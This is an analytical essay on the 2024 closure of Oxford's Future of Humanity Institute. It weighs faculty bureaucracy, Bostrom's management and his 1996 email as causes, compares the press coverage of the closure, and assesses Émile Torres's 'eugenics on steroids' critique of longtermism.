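The finding deserves weight because the investigation had lasted seven months and the university had begun by condemning Bostrom. It shows how Oxford judged his character and sincerity. But the public evidence for it is an excerpt that Bostrom added below the apology on his website, with an ellipsis where he left something out. The excerpt includes no reasons for the finding and doesn't show whether the investigators asked him if he still believed the claim about IQ. They may have concluded that he no longer believed it, or that a person can believe it without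 holding racist views.

In the excerpt, the investigators also credit Bostrom with acknowledging the distress he had caused and with "deep and meaningful reflection". The January apology doesn't mention anyone's distress, so the investigators must have relied partly on what he did or told them afterwards, whereas Anthony was judging the published text. Bostrom could have been sincere, and free of racist views by 2023, and still have published an apology that didn't retract his claim about race and intelligence.

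## The closure of the institute in April 2024

Oxford told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist, and it closed his Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. The institute's troubles had begun before the email affair. According to its closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

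The freeze did so much damage because FHI relied on short contracts. The institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), explains that dismissing anyone at Oxford was almost impossible, so FHI gave new staff contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. With that much turnover, an organisation shrinks quickly once it can't recruit. According to Ough's article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* in the magazine Asterisk (November 2024), FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but by June 2022 its headcount was back to its 2017 level. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer.

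### Musk in the headline

The headline of Nick Robins-Early's report in the Guardian on 19 April 2024 identified Bostrom only by a famous donor, as an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher". The headline of Andrew Anthony's longer article in the Observer on 28 April began with an accusation, "Eugenics on steroids". Neither headline mentioned AI or existential risk.

Bostrom told the Guardian that a "pressure to conform" had built up, although most of his researchers were no longer philosophers, and that "there was a death by bureaucracy". The Oxford Times reprinted his explanation.

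In his book chapter, Ough complained that the Guardian had emphasised a single donation to invoke Musk, its "favourite folk devil". FHI's accounts mostly support him. James Martin's school at Oxford gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million by 2014. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £0.9 million for research into whether insurers were endangering themselves by all relying on the same catastrophe models. Musk's money came in 2015 through a charity, the Future of Life Institute, whose first round of grants gave FHI's researchers $1.8 million.

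Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together, these gifts were more than ten times as large as the grants from Musk's charity. The 2018 gift was the largest in the faculty's history at the time.

Other outlets give different figures for Musk's gift. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reported that he donated £1 million, while the Oxford Times wrote that FHI received only part of a £1 million grant. None of these sums makes him the institute's main backer. The Guardian's headline wasn't false, since Musk had supported Bostrom with money and praise, and Ough calls his gift the first major funding for work on AI safety. But the headline would mislead readers about who had mainly funded the institute.

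### Trouble with the faculty

Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" for the closure. One of FHI's administrators invented a unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

The delays sometimes stopped work altogether. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a forecasting project during the first wave of Covid-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered to pay, but the extension never happened. The university found the grant too complicated to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside programmers.

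The faculty had complaints of its own. Ough reports that FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which the faculty kept paying for. These petty complaints reflected a real mismatch. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and a comment in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, an online discussion, compared it to a colourful fish that had grown too big for its hole in the reef. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

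Sandberg puts part of the blame on FHI. He writes that it "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" and that it several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. His report is sympathetic to FHI, which makes these admissions more believable than his complaints about the faculty.

The dates fit this explanation well. In 2019, before the freeze, FHI's staff listed possible threats to the institute's survival in a shared document, and many of them suggested administrative trouble. The large 2018 grant had probably added to the strain, because spending it meant hiring people, which created work for the faculty. Much of the money remained unspent. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which staff told Ough was poorly received.

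Oxford has said little in public about its reasons. It told Cherwell that closing FHI had been a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received the same statement.

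Bostrom told Ough that the university said it closed FHI because it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage it. The unspent grant makes that plausible. But within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about the future of AI. Although a new lab may need much less administration than FHI did, the faculty was evidently willing to host work on the subject, so it probably objected to FHI in particular.

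### Bostrom as a manager

In March 2023 an anonymous effective altruist put much of the blame on Bostrom in *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*. The post claimed that FHI had lost between five and ten administrators in a decade because of his persistent micromanagement, and that he had discouraged investment in the relationship with the university. It also said the faculty had imposed the freeze until FHI solved its administrative problems.

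Owen Cotton-Barratt had made a similar accusation under his own name, which matters because anonymous accusations are weak evidence. He ran FHI's programme for young researchers and resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which Ough has read, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

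Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked closely with Bostrom from 2011 to 2015, partly defended him in a reply to the anonymous post. He thought nobody else could have created FHI, because it took a stubborn person to resist the usual pressures of academic life. But he also thought this stubbornness had contributed to FHI's problems. During his time there, he had regularly talked Bostrom out of ideas that would needlessly annoy the university. He suggested appointing a co-director with real authority. Habryka agreed that Bostrom had overstretched himself by letting FHI grow so large, but thought that if it could no longer do its old kind of work, it should close rather than carry on without him.

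Several people in that discussion argued about the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford group concerned with how to do the most good. One saw it as proof that such a group could work well with the university. Another replied that its research was less strange than FHI's and its methods closer to ordinary academic work. Ough also noted that it had survived the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy. The comparison is weaker now because the Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025 after seven years, compared with FHI's nineteen.

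Poor management and bureaucracy are compatible explanations for the closure, since a slow faculty and a director who disliked dealing with it would each have made the other worse. The critics add that a different director might have avoided the freeze, and Sandberg's own admissions make that believable.

### Did the email close the institute?

The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before Bostrom published it. It could have influenced the decision not to renew contracts, which came in late 2023, after the apology, the suspension and the investigation.

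It might have done so in two ways. It damaged FHI's reputation, and at least one researcher left over it. Jonas Sandbrink, who according to the anonymous post was the last full-time member of the biosecurity group, cited the director's "upsetting behaviour and careless attitude" when he resigned. The suspension also removed Bostrom when FHI most needed someone to negotiate for it. In these last years senior staff considered appointing a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university or moving to the Faculty of Physics. None of these plans worked. Ough reports that staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to Physics.

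Besides the email, there was a scandal over Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had planned to spend heavily on longtermist causes. He went bankrupt in late 2022, and his fraud embarrassed people associated with effective altruism.

Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. Oxford hasn't contradicted him. The denial is weak evidence, because a university that had just cleared Bostrom could hardly give the email as its reason. Most likely, the freeze had already made FHI small and fragile by 2022, and the email then made it harder to rescue. At a farewell gathering in an Oxford pub, Toby Ord called the institute's closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed.

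### "Eugenics on steroids"

The phrase in the Observer's headline comes from Émile Torres, the critic who had found the email. Torres used it in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, an essay Truthdig published in January 2023, shortly after the apology. Torres was describing longtermism, whereas the Observer's headline applied the phrase to FHI's legacy, and Cherwell presented it as an accusation against the institute. The change has some basis, since FHI helped to create longtermism, but it makes a judgement about an ideology look like a description of the researchers' daily work.

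Besides citing the email, Torres argues that many longtermists share the old eugenicists' ambition on a larger scale. The eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock, while many longtermists hope to replace it with a superior "posthuman" one. There is also a historical link through Julian Huxley, a biologist who developed the idea of transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Huxley wrote in 1950 that humanity would at last be "consciously fulfilling its real destiny". Torres compares this with Ord's claim, in *The Precipice* (2020), that preserving humanity for ever as it now is might squander most of its potential. Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, a later piece in the same series, discusses this history again.

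The essay is most convincing on inherited intelligence. Torres quotes Bostrom's early remark about "dysgenic pressures" and a 2017 chapter in which he and Sandberg wrote that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores of black and white people. Bostrom also co-wrote a 2014 paper on choosing embryos for intelligence. The most extreme method it considered was to pick the most promising embryos, breed new ones from their stem cells and repeat this ten times, which might raise IQ by as much as 130 points.

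If influential people believe that the future depends on having more intelligence, and that much of it is inherited, their prejudices about who is intelligent could affect whose children they think the world needs, even if nobody proposes forced sterilisation. This worry is reasonable, and Bostrom's 1996 email makes it more so.

Other parts of the essay are weaker. Torres writes at length about podcasts that longtermists appeared on and people who praised their books, which shows little about what FHI believed. The essay itself quotes a guide to transhumanism, written mostly by Bostrom, that condemns the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and rejects their "racialist and classist assumptions". Torres also admits that some longtermists don't hold the views the essay attacks.

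Bostrom's defenders can reply that *Superintelligence* treats genetic selection as one possible route to greater intelligence, not as a programme to carry out. The book considers five routes: AI, copying a brain into software, improving human biology (which includes selecting embryos), connecting brains to computers, and organising people better. Bostrom thinks embryo selection would be slow, because the children have to grow up, and he expects machines eventually to reach much higher levels of intelligence. Most of the book is about the control problem.

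This defends the book well, but not everything Bostrom wrote, since he does favour some kinds of enhancement. FHI's history is a stronger defence of him. Sandberg reports that the institute's main work on cognitive enhancement was ending by 2010, because enhancement's likely effects looked minor beside those of AI and global catastrophes. The embryo paper came later, but it was one paper among many on other subjects. "Eugenics" is therefore a poor summary of nineteen years of research, even for someone who accepts Torres's opinion of the early work.

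The words "on steroids" are also a problem, because eugenics is about heredity and a mind that runs on a computer has none. Torres could answer that the wish to replace people with something better is what matters, not the method. But then the word "eugenics" adds little to the argument except its terrible associations.

A longtermist reply, *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics. Its author finds it more reasonable to worry that some longtermist proposals could make inequality worse. That concession seems right, because the rich would probably be the first to buy an expensive way of having cleverer children.

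### Other accounts of the closure

404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* led with AI and took its explanation of the closure from FHI's statement. Despite its headline, Cherwell's article began with bureaucracy and mentioned the email and Bankman-Fried later, without claiming that either had caused the closure. BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors* introduced FHI as a source of "controversial bioethical ideas". The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* followed Sandberg in emphasising bureaucracy and university politics.

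These outlets agreed more about why FHI had closed than about what it was known for. They drew mainly on FHI's own statement or Sandberg's report, so their agreement does not confirm either account.

Ough did far more reporting of his own. He interviewed Bostrom and many former staff, and he described FHI's faults as well as the university's. But most of the people he quotes had worked at FHI, and his account, the fullest of the closure, lacks the faculty's side. Several of them told him that relations had worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

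Ough gives FHI a great deal of credit. Jan Leike, after working there, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Owain Evans helped create a widely used test of whether models' answers are true. The Centre for the Governance of AI began as FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. FHI also did early work on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration.

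Ough's 2025 chapter is more careful about what would have happened without FHI. He thinks AI governance would still have developed, but later and with less expertise. He also concedes that company heads such as Sam Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Sandberg admits that on many subjects outside associates did "the lion's share" of building the field.

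Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, was much harsher. She told Ough that a good part of the research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She thinks researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce existential risks such as AI, disease and climate change, instead of treating each as a separate topic. Ough reports that FHI usually answered that such work is valid but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small institute.

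Bostrom was working in an Alpine chalet when Oxford closed FHI. He told Ough that the closure was a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out", and that he wished he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020. He spent part of 2024 promoting *Deep Utopia*, a book about what life might be like if superintelligence turned out well. Some readers took the book as a sign of new optimism, but he said his thinking had not fundamentally changed. He also said he had had his "fill of academia".

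Bostrom is now director of research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded, according to his website's *Media resources and contact information*. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future, which was much of what FHI did. The initiative has been a company since August 2023, the month Oxford cleared him.
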